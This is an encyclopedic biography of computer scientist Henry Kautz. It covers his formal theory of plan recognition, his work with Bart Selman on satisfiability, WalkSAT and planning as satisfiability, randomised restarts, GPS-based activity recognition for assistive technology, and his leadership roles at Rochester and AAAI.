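# Henry Kautz: career, research and public views on AI

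## Education and the theory of plan recognition, 1974–1989

Henry Kautz (born 1956) is an American computer scientist who has worked on logical reasoning, planning and inferring human behaviour from data. He spent thirteen years at Bell Labs and then AT&T Laboratories, and taught at the University of Washington, the University of Rochester and the University of Virginia. From 2018 to 2022 he directed the division of the US National Science Foundation that funds research in artificial intelligence. He began among researchers who wrote knowledge down by hand in logic and later turned to learning from data, a shift that was also the main change in the field. He has also spoken in public about the dangers of AI.

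### Symbolic AI and planning around 1980

When Kautz started graduate work in computer science, much AI research was in what is now called symbolic AI, in which programmers represent knowledge as explicit statements and programs reason over them by rules. INTERNIST, a medical program meant to cover almost all of internal medicine, used a network of causes entered by its builders to work from a patient's symptoms to possible diseases. Researchers half-jokingly divided themselves into "neats", who wanted formal theories, and "scruffies", who followed their intuitions. Kautz was a neat, though he opened his doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition* (1987), with limericks mocking the neats. One advises anyone whose thesis is "utterly vacuous" to use first-order predicate calculus, the standard language of formal logic.

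Planning, the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, already had a careful formal treatment. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had shown how to describe the effects of actions in logic, so that a program could prove that a series of actions reaches the goal. The difficulty was having to state everything an action leaves unchanged. Picking up a block does not change its colour, but a program cannot conclude this unless someone states it, and a great many such statements are needed. Researchers call this the frame problem, and one of the tools they developed for it later became central to Kautz's thesis.

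Kautz entered the Case Institute of Technology in 1974, moved to Cornell University a year later and graduated in 1978 with degrees in mathematics and English. After a year as a systems analyst in Buffalo, he held a fellowship in creative writing at Johns Hopkins University, where he wrote two plays that were professionally produced and received a master's degree in 1980. That autumn he went to the University of Toronto, where C. Raymond Perrault supervised his 1982 master's thesis on a logic for planning. Perrault had worked with James F. Allen on how listeners infer a speaker's intentions, and Allen became Kautz's doctoral supervisor at the University of Rochester. Kautz finished his doctorate in the spring of 1987 while working as a consultant at Bell Labs. His CV dates his post as a scientist there from July of that year.

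### The theory

Plan recognition means inferring what someone is trying to do from the actions observed so far. By the mid-1980s, several groups had written programs for it. One program read short descriptions of a person's actions and inferred the plan behind them. Another advised users of MACSYMA, a system for manipulating equations, on where their attempts had gone wrong. Kautz saw that these programs could generate possible interpretations but used rules of thumb to choose among them, and that nobody had stated which conclusions the evidence justified. He wanted a definition of the right answer that did not depend on any particular program. *Generalized Plan Recognition* (Kautz and Allen, 1986), a six-page conference paper, presented the theory, and Kautz's thesis followed a year later with proofs, algorithms and worked examples.

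The theory starts from a library of events, which Kautz called an event hierarchy. Some links in the hierarchy mean "is a kind of". Making spaghetti is a kind of making noodles, or in logic, for every x, if MakeSpaghetti(x) then MakeNoodles(x). Other links mean "is a step of". Making noodles, making a sauce and boiling the noodles are all steps of making a pasta dish. The formula for making a pasta dish also includes conditions, such as that the same cook performs each step and that the boiling comes after the noodle-making. Kautz used the term End events for the events at the top of the hierarchy, which are not steps of anything larger. His cooking library has two kinds of End event, preparing a meal and washing dishes.

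Such a library supports inference in one direction only. If someone is making a pasta dish, it follows that they will boil something. But if someone fetches a gun, it does not follow that they are going hunting, or robbing a bank, or doing anything else in the library. Kautz closed this gap with assumptions that a program can compute from the library before it receives a single observation:

- The listed kinds of an event are all the kinds there are. A sauce that is neither Alfredo nor pesto must be marinara, if the library has only those three.
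- Two types of event exclude each other unless one is a kind of the other or some third type is a kind of both. A pasta dish is therefore not a meat dish, until someone adds meat ravioli to the library.
- Every action that is not an End event is a step of some larger event in the library.

Most of the theory's inferences depend on the last assumption. If hunting and bank robbery are the only plans in the library that include fetching a gun, then a person who fetches a gun is doing one or the other.

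These assumptions still treat each observation separately. Suppose the same person now goes to a bank, which is a step in robbing it and also a step in cashing a cheque. She could be a hunter who needs cash. Here Kautz appealed to Occam's razor and preferred the explanation with the fewest separate plans. He set out a series of statements: there are no End events, there is at most one, there are at most two, and so on. The observer adopts the strongest statement that is consistent with the observations. In this case that is "at most one", and robbery is the only single plan that includes both steps. If the observer knows that no robbery is taking place, the strongest consistent statement is "at most two", and the observer concludes that she is going hunting and cashing a cheque. Where several equally simple explanations remain, the observer concludes only what they have in common.

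Kautz's construction applies circumscription, a technique that McCarthy published in 1980. Circumscription is the assumption that the only things that have a property are those that can be shown to have it. If nothing in a description of a table puts an object on top of a certain block, one assumes that the top of the block is clear. Kautz applied the same idea to events, assuming that the library contains every kind of event and that every action has a larger purpose. Circumscription is generally hard to use because McCarthy's formula ranges over all possible properties and there is no mechanical way to pick the useful ones. Kautz proved that for event hierarchies a simple procedure writes out the needed assumptions about the library as ordinary first-order statements, with nothing lost. He handled the preference for few plans separately because a program cannot always find the strongest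 consistent statement.

### Marinara, then noodles

A cooking example from the thesis combines these parts. An observer learns that a cook is making marinara sauce. Two dishes in the library use it, spaghetti marinara and chicken marinara, so the cook is making one of them. The observer cannot yet tell which, but can conclude that the cook is preparing a meal, because both dishes are meals.

Next the observer learns that the cook is also making noodles. Only pasta dishes have noodles as a step, so the cook must be making a pasta dish. One End event is enough to explain both the sauce and the noodles, so the observer assumes that the cook is making a single dish, rather than chicken marinara and a separate pasta dish. Chicken marinara is a meat dish, and the library has no dish that is both meat and pasta, so the observer concludes that the dish is spaghetti marinara.

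The conclusion that the cook is making spaghetti marinara also shows that the noodles mentioned in the second report must be spaghetti, since the dish calls for it. The observer can then predict that the cook will have to boil them. Kautz remarked that a helpful observer might fetch a pot of water, and an enemy might shut off the water supply.

A cook with many guests might well be making chicken marinara and fettuccine Alfredo at the same time, which would be consistent with both reports. But the theory allows for several plans at once only when no single plan fits. In another of Kautz's examples, a computer user copies the file "foo" to "bar", copies "jack" to "sprat" and then deletes "foo". No single plan in the library covers all three commands, so the observer concludes that the user is renaming "foo" and either renaming or modifying "jack".

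Kautz identified several weaknesses in the theory. The plan library has to be complete, and the theory assumes that people act with a purpose and carry out their plans correctly, but people make mistakes and change their minds. When explaining the observations takes more than one plan, the number of ways to group them can grow exponentially. The theory can also drop a conclusion too easily. In one of his stories, Leo needs cash, takes out his shotgun, goes to the bank, and is later seen in the woods. A reader concludes after three sentences that Leo is robbing the bank and still believes it after the fourth. Under the basic theory, the fourth sentence requires a second plan, and the robbery becomes only one of several possibilities. Kautz therefore developed a version that processes observations in order and keeps earlier conclusions of this kind.

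His programs solved the thesis's small examples in a few seconds, but he left open how the method would perform on a library of realistic size. He also assumed that observations came as ready-made descriptions such as "making noodles". Much of his later work on sensor data addressed the separate problem of getting from hand movements to such descriptions.

### The case for probability

The main objection came from Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman, who proposed in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (1991) to choose the plans with the highest probability. Their method uses facts about the world to build a Bayesian network, a graph of events and how the probability of each depends on others. It then evaluates the network given the observed actions.

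Kautz's theory compares explanations by the number of plans they involve, regardless of how common those plans are. In *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring*, Pynadath and Wellman (1995) illustrated this with a story borrowed from Charniak and Goldman, in which Jack packed a bag and went to the airport. He could have been going on holiday or planning to plant a bomb on a plane. Each explanation involves one plan, so counting plans gives no reason to prefer the holiday.

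The difficulty also arises when there is no tie, as invented numbers for the gun and bank example show. Suppose that on a given day one person in a hundred goes hunting, one in ten cashes a cheque and one in a million robs a bank. If hunting and cashing cheques are independent, one person in a thousand does both. The rule of fewest plans still selects the robbery, although the innocent pair of plans is a thousand times more common.

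Probability theory also explains why the rule often works. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis H given the observed actions A is

P(H | A) = P(A | H) × P(H) / P(A).

If all plans are equally common, with probability p, and independent, then a hypothesis with one plan has a prior probability of p and a hypothesis with two plans has p². If both account for all the actions, the one with fewer plans is more probable. Kautz made essentially this argument in his thesis. In *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999) used it to support Bayesian inference instead, arguing that Bayesian inference keeps the preference for simple explanations when the candidate plans are equally likely and also handles cases where they are not.

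In *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, Kautz (1991) acknowledged that a major strength of the probabilistic approach was its ability to treat some plans as likelier than others in advance. He defended his logical approach by arguing that an observer must also fill in a plan's details, such as the agent, the time and the particular supermarket, as well as choose between hypotheses. Because these details vary, even a small plan library can describe an infinite number of specific plans. A network with one entry for every possible plan cannot cover them all, whereas an observer using logic can deduce the missing details. He also noted that Bayesian analyses rely on closure assumptions too, usually unstated, that the listed hypotheses exclude each other and that the list is complete.

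Neither logic nor probability clearly required less computation. Charniak and Goldman acknowledged in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (1989) that calculating the probabilities is intractable in general. Pynadath and Wellman added in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (2000) that a network representing every observation eventually becomes too large to use as observations accumulate. But Kautz's logic-based algorithms could also take exponential time in the worst case.

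The critics were right on the central point. Kautz had suggested in his thesis that probabilities could be used later to rank the explanations that the logical method had not ruled out. That would deal with Jack at the airport but not with the bank, because by then the rule of fewest plans has already discarded the likelier explanation. The stronger case for the logical theory is that it made the problem precise. It spelled out what an observer has to assume to infer purposes from actions, and it allowed the observer to conclude "one of these two" when the evidence could not settle which. Later researchers, including those who preferred probability, compared their own work with it.

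### Reasoning about time and the 1989 award

Plans also depend on the order of events, which the thesis represented using a system Allen had published in 1983. Allen took intervals of time as the basic objects and listed the ways two of them can be related, such as one coming before, meeting, overlapping or falling within the other. A program can combine such facts to derive new ones. If mixing the dough comes before rolling it, and rolling comes before boiling, then mixing comes before boiling. Marc Vilain and Kautz examined how much computation this takes in *Constraint Propagation Algorithms for Temporal Reasoning*, presented at the same 1986 conference as *Generalized Plan Recognition*. They showed that deriving all the consequences of a set of facts is intractable in Allen's interval language, which means that no known method keeps running times from becoming impractically long as the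 number of facts grows. It is tractable in a simpler language of time points, where one point comes before, after or at the same moment as another. Part of the interval language translates into this simpler one, so a program that uses only that part can run much faster, though it can express less.

In 1989 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main scientific meetings, gave Kautz its Computers and Thought Award, the leading prize for AI researchers under 35. The award is named after a 1963 anthology whose royalties originally paid for it. It honours a researcher's work as a whole. Two years after his doctorate, Kautz's work consisted mainly of the theory of plan recognition, the results on temporal reasoning and his first papers from Bell Labs.

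## Bell Labs and the partnership with Bart Selman, 1987–2000

According to his CV, Kautz became a scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories in Murray Hill, New Jersey, in July 1987 and headed its Principles of Artificial Intelligence Research Department from July 1994 to June 1997. He was then a technology leader at AT&T Laboratories in Florham Park until August 2000. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main US-based scientific society, elected him a fellow in 1997.

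Kautz did much of his work in these years with Bart Selman, a computer scientist with a doctorate from the University of Toronto who now teaches at Cornell. Kautz's programs for plan recognition could take exponential time in the worst case, as could most other programs that reasoned in logic. He and Selman studied what a program can still do when exact reasoning may be too slow.

### Satisfiability and knowledge compilation

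Much of their work concerned satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Programs usually take the formula as a list of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause joins variables, or their negations, with "or". Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

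SAT was the first problem proved to be NP-complete (Greenwald, *Satisfiability*, 2024). A fast method for it would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers doubt that one exists, and all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Even so, engineers were using SAT programs to verify hardware and software by 2008, because the formulas that come up in practice are often much easier than the worst ones (Gomes, Kautz and colleagues, *Satisfiability Solvers*, 2008).

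Selman and Kautz sped up reasoning by doing the hard part in advance, which they called knowledge compilation. Deduction is fast with Horn clauses, which have at most one variable without a "not", such as "if it rains and the window is open, the floor gets wet". Their method approximates a body of knowledge by two sets of Horn clauses, one logically stronger than the original and one weaker. Anything that follows from the weaker set also follows from the original, and anything that does not follow from the stronger set does not follow from the original either. The program needs the slow method only for questions that cannot be answered from either set. Computing the two sets is hard, so the method is worthwhile only when a program has many questions to answer from the same knowledge.

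### From GSAT to WalkSAT

Another way is local search, which starts from a guessed solution and repairs it with small changes, but is not guaranteed to find an answer. By 1990 researchers had used it to place large numbers of queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, but many assumed this puzzle was simply easy. On SAT, they expected local search to get stuck with a few clauses still unsatisfied.

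Selman, Hector Levesque and David Mitchell showed otherwise in 1992 with a program called GSAT. It starts by randomly setting each variable to true or false, then repeatedly flips whichever variable leaves the fewest clauses unsatisfied. Selman and Kautz reported in *An Empirical Study of Greedy Local Search for Satisfiability Testing* that GSAT could solve hard random formulas about ten times larger than the Davis-Putnam procedure could. Davis-Putnam was the standard systematic method, which works through the possible assignments and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

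GSAT reduces the number of failing clauses quickly at first, then spends most of its time on plateaus, where its flips leave that number unchanged. In *Noise Strategies for Improving Local Search* (1994), Selman, Kautz and Cohen compared three ways of adding randomness to help it leave these plateaus. The best was a "mixed random walk", which sometimes makes GSAT's usual best move and sometimes flips a random variable from a failing clause. With this change, GSAT solved hard random formulas with 2,000 variables, at a time when systematic programs reached about 400.

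WalkSAT, which came out of the same work, makes the failing clause the starting point of every move. Kautz, Sabharwal and Selman (2008), in *Incomplete Algorithms*, describe a procedure with these steps:

1. Give every variable a random value.
2. If every clause holds, stop. Otherwise pick a failing clause at random.
3. For each variable in that clause, find its break count, the number of clauses that hold now but would fail after a flip.
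4. If some variable has a break count of zero, flip it. Otherwise, with probability p, flip a random variable in the clause, and with probability 1 − p flip the one with the lowest break count. Return to step 2.

If the program reaches a set number of flips without success, it starts again from a new random assignment.

Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Bob and Carol. Let A, B and C stand for inviting each of them, with four conditions:

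- A or B
- not A or C
- not B or C
- not A or not C

The random first guess is to invite Ann alone, so A is true and B and C are false. Only "not A or C" fails. Flipping A would break "A or B", and flipping C would break "not A or not C", so both variables have a break count of one. If the program flips C, Ann and Carol are both invited and "not A or not C" fails. A and C again each have a break count of one. Flipping C would undo the last move, but the program breaks ties at random, so it will not go back and forth forever. If it flips A this time, only Carol remains and "A or B" fails. Flipping A back would break "not A or not C", but flipping B breaks nothing. The program flips B and reaches the only solution, which is to invite Bob and Carol.

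The number of failing clauses stayed at one until the last flip, so counting failures alone would have shown no progress. Some progress could still be expected in d, the number of variables on which the current assignment differs from any fixed satisfying assignment. At least one variable in a failing clause must differ from that solution, so if the clause has k variables and the program flips one of them at random, d falls by one with probability at least 1/k.

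With two variables per clause, each flip has at least an even chance of moving closer to the solution, so random flipping alone finds it quickly, in about n² flips. With three variables per clause, the chance may be only one in three, and the walk tends to drift away from the solution. The best guarantees are then exponential. A simple random walk that restarts after every 3n flips needs about (4/3)ⁿ attempts, ignoring smaller factors. For 100 variables that is roughly 3 × 10¹², far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. WalkSAT does better in practice by using break counts, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for it.

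According to Kautz, Selman and McAllester in *Walksat in the 2004 SAT Competition*, the check for a break count of zero and the amount of randomness, p, are both crucial to Walksat's performance. Random formulas with three variables per clause usually need a p of about 0.5, while formulas that encode practical problems often need less. The three had found in 1997 that a good setting is close to the value that minimises the ratio of the average number of failing clauses during a run to its standard deviation. A program can estimate this ratio from short trial runs, without first solving the formula.

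Schuurmans and Southey (2001), who developed a competing local search method, called the random walk perhaps the most significant early improvement on GSAT. WalkSAT can find a solution but cannot prove that none exists, and it does poorly on some formulas that have solutions. *Walksat stalls well below the satisfiability threshold* (2016) proves that a basic version, which flips a random variable in the failing clause without using break counts, fails on random formulas with long clauses, even when they have far fewer clauses than would make them unsatisfiable. In experiments with three variables per clause, the full algorithm's running time grew only in proportion to the number of variables up to about 4.2 clauses per variable, close to the point where solutions disappear. Selman and Kautz still distribute the program on the *Walksat Home Page*, with a version 58 dated August 2026.

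### Planning as satisfiability

In 1992 Kautz and Selman applied SAT to planning. Around 1970 researchers had tried planning with general theorem-proving programs, which searched for a proof that a plan exists. They found these programs too slow and turned to specialised planners. Kautz and Selman returned to logic, but they wrote a formula whose satisfying assignments are the plans of a given length and used a SAT program to find one.

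Every fact and action in the formula carries a time. Suppose a parcel and a truck are at a depot, and the goal is to have the parcel in the truck one step later. Among the clauses are:

- not in₁ (the parcel is not in the truck at time 1)
- in₂ (the parcel is in the truck at time 2)
- in₁ or not in₂ or load₁ (if the parcel is in the truck at time 2, it was there already or someone loaded it at time 1)
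- not load₁ or truck-at-depot₁ (loading requires the truck to be at the depot)

The first three clauses force load₁ to be true, so that action is the plan. If the truck starts elsewhere, truck-at-depot₁ is false and the formula has no solution. The planner then writes a longer formula with room for two actions, and the SAT program finds "drive to the depot, then load". A planner that does not know the right length can search for it. If the shortest plan has seven steps, the planner might try two, four and eight, find a plan at eight, and then try six and seven.

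The third clause deals with the frame problem. In the 1992 encoding, Kautz and Selman stated which facts each action left unchanged. Clauses like the third one instead require an action to account for every change. They also allow several actions in the same step, provided the actions do not interfere with each other.

Fixing the plan's length also makes the problem easier in theory. Some planning problems have only exponentially long plans, so planning in general is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. If the planner looks only for plans of reasonable length, the problem is NP-complete, like SAT.

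The size of the formula still matters. If each way of moving a block from one block to another has its own proposition, a problem with n blocks needs about n³ propositions per step. Kautz and Selman reduced this to 3n by using separate propositions for which block moves, where it comes from and where it goes. With 19 blocks, the number per step falls from 6,859 to 57.

### The 1996 benchmarks

In 1992 Kautz and Selman still thought that planning needed systematic search. They reversed that view in *Pushing the Envelope* (1996), after running WalkSAT on several problems that other planners could not solve. They compared it with Graphplan, which Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst had published the year before. Graphplan builds a graph with alternating layers of facts and actions, marks which actions exclude each other, and searches the graph for a plan. Kautz and Selman ran WalkSAT on formulas converted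 automatically from Graphplan's graphs and on formulas they wrote by hand. The test problems included rocket and logistics problems, which involve moving cargo between places, and blocks problems, which involve rearranging stacks.

| Problem | Time steps / actions | Graphplan | WalkSAT, converted graph | WalkSAT, hand-written formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 7 / 34 | 520 s | 4.7 s | 0.1 s |
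| Logistics | 13 / 65 | no plan found | 240 s | 1.9 s |
| Blocks, smaller | 9 / 18 | 27,115 s | formula too large | 22 s |
| Blocks, 19 blocks | 18 / 36 | no plan found | formula too large | 937 s |

For the 19-block problem, WalkSAT found a plan of 36 operations that put only one block temporarily on the table. A known quick method, which puts blocks on the table and then builds the goal stacks, would have used 58 operations and put 12 blocks temporarily on the table. Kautz and Selman knew of no other planner that could find the shortest plan for a blocks problem of this size without advice specific to stacking blocks.

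WalkSAT found the plan with 18 time steps but could not show that it was the shortest. For that they used Tableau, a systematic SAT program, which proved that no plan with 17 time steps exists but could not find the 18-step plan itself.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage over Graphplan. On the rocket problem, WalkSAT was about a hundred times faster even with a formula converted from Graphplan's graph, which is good evidence for the search method. Most of the remaining gain came from formulas that Kautz and Selman wrote using their understanding of each problem, while Graphplan worked from a standard description. The times also excluded the work of constructing the formulas. On an artificial problem designed to test whether planners could put actions in the right order, Graphplan scaled better than either SAT program.

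### Blackbox and SatPlan

Blackbox, which Kautz and Selman released in 1998, removed the need to write formulas by hand. A user gives it a problem in the standard planning notation. Blackbox builds Graphplan's graph and uses the graph's record of conflicting actions to rule out many combinations. It then converts what remains into a formula, simplifies it and passes it to one or more SAT programs. If they find no plan, Blackbox extends the graph by a layer and tries again. It took about six minutes to find a 105-action plan for a logistics problem with 10¹⁶ possible states.

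Size remained a problem because the formula needs a copy of every relevant fact and action for every time step. Long plans with many objects can therefore exhaust a computer's memory. Even for the smaller blocks problem in the table, Graphplan's graph had 18,069 nodes and more than a million pairs of mutually exclusive items.

Heuristic-search planners, such as HSP and FF, became strong competitors around 2000. They build a plan one action at a time and estimate how far each state is from the goal by ignoring anything that actions undo. They avoid writing out the whole problem at every time step, and often find a usable plan much faster. But in their usual form they do not guarantee the shortest plan.

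The SAT approach continued to perform well when the goal was to find the shortest plan. SatPlan, the successor to Blackbox, won first place in the optimal track of the international planning competition in 2004 and 2006. Jörg Hoffmann, who had written FF, co-wrote the 2006 entry with Kautz and Selman. Kautz lists that entry with the earlier papers in *STRIPS Planning as Boolean Satisfiability Testing*. "Optimal" here meant the fewest time steps. Because several actions can share a step, such a plan may still contain more actions than necessary.

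In 2014, AAAI gave *Pushing the Envelope* an honourable mention for its Classic Paper Award, for establishing SAT as a wide-ranging method for planning. That assessment seems fair. WalkSAT first made the approach fast, but the approach outlasted that pairing because systematic SAT programs improved greatly after 1996, partly through clause learning, which Kautz later studied in Washington.

### Randomised restarts and ReferralWeb

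Kautz and Selman also worked with Carla Gomes on making systematic search faster. A systematic program has to choose which variable to try next, and the three let it choose at random among options that looked about equally good. Running times on a single problem then varied enormously, with some runs finishing almost at once while others seemed never to end. In such cases the chance that a run lasts longer than time t can fall as slowly as t^(−α), where α is a small positive number. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, and when α is 1 or less, the idealised distribution has an infinite average running time.

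The remedy is to stop a run after a fixed time and restart it with new random choices. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − q)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. In an invented example, half of all runs take one second and the other half take a million seconds. Restarting after each second reduces the average time from about 500,000 seconds to two. Restarts bring no such benefit when long runs are already rare enough, and it can be hard to pick a good cut-off for a new problem.

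Gomes, Selman and Kautz presented this method in *Boosting Combinatorial Search through Randomization* (1998), which won the 2016 AAAI Classic Paper Award. AAAI cited the paper for introducing randomisation and restarts into complete solvers, which can prove that no solution exists as well as find one. A paper by Wolfram Burgard and colleagues on a robot museum guide also received the award that year.

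ReferralWeb, another project with Selman, used public web pages to map professional communities. It searched for names that appeared close together, for instance as co-authors of a paper, and took this as a sign that the people knew each other. A user could ask for an expert on a topic and see a chain of acquaintances leading to that person, who might be more willing to answer a question that came through a colleague. The links were guesses, because people named on the same page may never have met.

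## Washington, Kodak and Rochester: inferring behaviour from data, 2000–2018

Kautz joined the University of Washington in Seattle as an associate professor in 2000 and became a full professor in 2004. There he returned to plan recognition, the subject of his thesis, but now worked on inferring what a person is doing from sensor data such as GPS traces, a problem called activity recognition. His programs learned people's habits from recordings instead of using a hand-written library, and they gave their answers as probabilities.

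### Assisted Cognition

The first use he had in mind was helping people with Alzheimer's disease. In *An Overview of the Assisted Cognition Project* (2002), Kautz, Fox and colleagues noted that people in the early to middle stages of the disease can often still carry out the individual steps of a task, such as putting on a sock, but lose track of their order. A spouse's reminders can help them keep functioning for longer, but many carers become exhausted. The project began in autumn 2001 to build computer systems that could give some of these reminders. It brought together the university's computer scientists and Alzheimer's specialists, Intel, and Elite Care, a company that ran retirement homes.

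The group worked on two systems. The Activity Compass was a handheld device with a large arrow on its screen to direct someone who seemed lost. It would also learn its owner's routine. In a 2002 press release, the University of Washington gave the example of an owner who usually catches a bus at a certain hour. If the bus is five minutes from the stop and the owner is a ten-minute walk away, the device could suggest walking faster or taking another route. The Adaptive Prompter would use sensors around the home. If someone went into the bathroom in the morning, turned on the tap and then stood still, it would prompt them to pick up the toothbrush.

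One of the main difficulties was deciding when to leave people alone. A person walking somewhere unfamiliar may be going to a café that has just opened, while someone who has walked in circles for hours probably needs help. The system was therefore designed to weigh the benefit of a suggestion against the chance of misreading the situation and the harm a mistake could do. Kautz and colleagues thought needless prompts were likely to do more harm than good. In 2002, Kautz estimated that a complete AI carer was probably 20 to 30 years away, but he expected simpler tools much sooner.

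### Learning a traveller's habits

The Activity Compass needed a model of how its owner normally got around. Kautz worked on this with his colleague Dieter Fox and two doctoral students, Lin Liao and Donald Patterson. Patterson, Liao and colleagues presented the first model in *Inferring High-Level Behavior from Low-Level Sensors* (2003). It learned the traveller's mode of transport and likely route from three months of unlabelled GPS data that they had recorded themselves. Kautz's CV lists a ten-year impact award in 2013 from the conference series where the paper appeared.

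That model predicted movement from street to street and had no notion of a destination. The group added destinations in 2004, in a paper that won a best paper award at AAAI's conference. Liao, Patterson and colleagues described the full model in *Learning and Inferring Transportation Routines* (2007). It has three layers:

- The bottom layer covers position, speed and mode of transport: on foot, by bus, by car or inside a building. It places the traveller on a street map and keeps track of where the traveller left the car, since that is the only place from which they can drive off.
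- The middle layer covers the destination and the current leg of the trip, such as a bus ride between two particular stops.
- The top layer covers whether the traveller is following familiar habits or doing something new.

The upper layers change what the model expects below them. Someone travelling to work may usually turn left at a junction where the same person, going shopping, turns right. The program can therefore work backwards from a turn to a destination. In an invented example, the traveller is going to work with probability 0.6 and to the grocery store with probability 0.4. The traveller turns right at the next junction on 10% of trips to work and 90% of trips to the store. After a right turn, the probability of the store is

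0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86.

The real model has too many unknowns for an exact calculation like this, so the program uses a particle filter. The filter keeps a large set of guesses, each describing the traveller's whole situation. When a GPS reading arrives, the program moves every guess forward and multiplies its weight by the probability of that reading if the guess were right. It then copies guesses with high weights and drops those with low weights.

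The program also learns the traveller's habits from past trips. It first finds places where the person spends a long time or often changes mode of transport, and treats them as destinations, bus stops and car parks. It then estimates how the person moves between them.

One person wore a GPS unit for 60 days. The researchers trained the model on the first 30 days of data and tested it on the rest. It correctly identified the person's six most common destinations and all the bus stops and car parks the person often used. The table compares its destination predictions with those of a simpler model that uses only the last two places visited.

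| Share of destinations predicted correctly | Start of trip | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two places only | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Three-layer model | 66% | 75% | 82% | 98% |

The three-layer model started slightly behind because it used only the last place visited, but it improved as the trip went on. In half of cases, it also correctly predicted the route and mode of transport for the next 43 city blocks, compared with five blocks for a version without the upper layers.

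To detect mistakes, the program compares the model trained on the person's habits with an untrained one that contains only general facts about streets and transport. If the untrained model predicts the person's movements better, the person has probably left their routine. That may be deliberate, so the program calculates

P(error) = P(new behaviour) × P(error | new behaviour).

The researchers set the last factor by hand. It is low for people who seldom make mistakes, higher for people with cognitive disabilities, and close to 1 if the program has been given the destination and the person still leaves the usual route.

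In one test, the traveller told the system that he was going home and then took a bus towards a friend's house. The bus followed the route home for the first 700 seconds, and when it turned off, the estimated probability of an error rose sharply. When the system had not been given a destination, the estimate stayed low because the traveller was still on one of his normal routes.

Opportunity Knocks turned this into a service for people with intellectual disabilities or brain injuries who could manage most things but not public transport. A mobile phone sent GPS readings to a server and showed pictures of the user's most likely destinations. The user chose one, and if the probability of an error later passed 80%, the phone played the sound of a knock at a door. In a trial, a user who had carried the device for a month boarded the wrong bus. The phone alerted the user when the bus left the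 correct route, then directed them to another bus home.

Unlike the theory in Kautz's thesis, the model could handle new behaviour and mistakes, but only in travel. The accuracy figures come from a single person, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work for the people it was meant to help. Liao and colleagues also acknowledged a problem with their fixed cut-offs. They counted a place as a destination only if the person spent more than an hour there in total. This could exclude a school where a parent briefly drops off children, but a lower limit would include traffic lights. In *Extracting Places and Activities from GPS Traces* (2007), Liao, Fox and Kautz used the context of a person's activities to identify significant places more reliably.

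### Clause learning and model counting

Kautz continued to work on satisfiability (SAT) with his colleague Paul Beame and the doctoral students Ashish Sabharwal and Tian Sang. When a systematic SAT program reaches a contradiction, clause learning identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause ruling out that combination. In *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2004), Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal proved that clause learning can produce exponentially shorter proofs that no solution exists than basic backtracking can. Clause learning still dominated SAT solving when *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* appeared in 2020. Kautz, Beame and Sang, with two researchers from Toronto, also applied it to model counting, which asks how many assignments make a formula true (three for "A or B"). Counting is harder than finding one solution, but it is closely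 related to calculating probabilities in a Bayesian network. Their program splits a formula into parts that share no variables and stores the count for each part so that it can be reused. Learned clauses can make some of these counts too low, so the program discards any that may be wrong. On one formula with 90 variables it took 0.06 seconds, against 1,438 for an earlier program called relsat, although relsat was faster on three logistics problems. Sang, Bacchus and colleagues' *Combining Component Caching and Clause Learning for Effective Model Counting* (2004), which describes the program, won the 2024 Test-of-Time Award. The SAT Association gives the award to the most influential paper from its conference about 20 years earlier.

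### Kodak and the University of Rochester

Kautz left Seattle in 2006 and spent a year as director of intelligent systems at Kodak's research laboratories, according to his profile at the University of Rochester. He joined that university as a professor in 2007. Some of his next papers applied activity recognition to photography, with methods for discovering how the people in a photo collection are related and for identifying events from pictures combined with GPS traces. Kodak supported his research from 2006 to 2010 with a $165,000 gift.

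Kautz chaired Rochester's computer science department from January 2008 to June 2015. According to his CV, the faculty grew by 25% in that time and the number of majors by 300%, while women's share of the majors rose from 5% to 30%. The last two figures imply that the number of women majoring in the subject rose about 24-fold. Computer science was attracting more students across the United States in these years, so he was not responsible for all of the department's growth. But he hired its first faculty in human-computer interaction and created a degree track for students who wanted to combine computing with another subject.

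Kautz was president of AAAI from 2010 to 2012. In his 2012 presidential address, he argued that for much of its history AI had retreated from its founders' most ambitious goals, and he contrasted later research with the attempt to understand and replicate general intelligence. His own best-known programs, WalkSAT and the GPS model, were examples of that later research, since each did one kind of task well. According to his CV, he was elected a fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2007 and of the Association for Computing Machinery in 2014.

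From October 2014 to May 2018 Kautz was the founding director of Rochester's Goergen Institute for Data Science. In the University of Rochester's *Henry Kautz to direct intelligent systems division for NSF*, he recalled that the university had held its first forum on big data in 2012, before it had an institute or used the name "data science". He designed bachelor's and master's degrees in data science and got New York State's approval for them. He also led searches for faculty who would work across departments, and hired in network science, human-robot interaction, computational linguistics and digital media studies. A $3 million National Science Foundation grant paid for doctoral training that combined AI with cognitive science, and a smaller one brought in undergraduates to research music, media and the mind.

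### Choosing restaurants to inspect

At Rochester, Kautz also began to treat social media as sensor data. In 2012, he, his doctoral student Adam Sadilek and his colleague Vincent Silenzio showed that a program could detect Twitter users with flu symptoms from the wording of their posts. The three then turned to food poisoning. In 2013, Sadilek, Brennan and colleagues introduced nEmesis, a system they used to score restaurants in New York City. The scores had a weak but statistically significant correlation with the city's inspection results.

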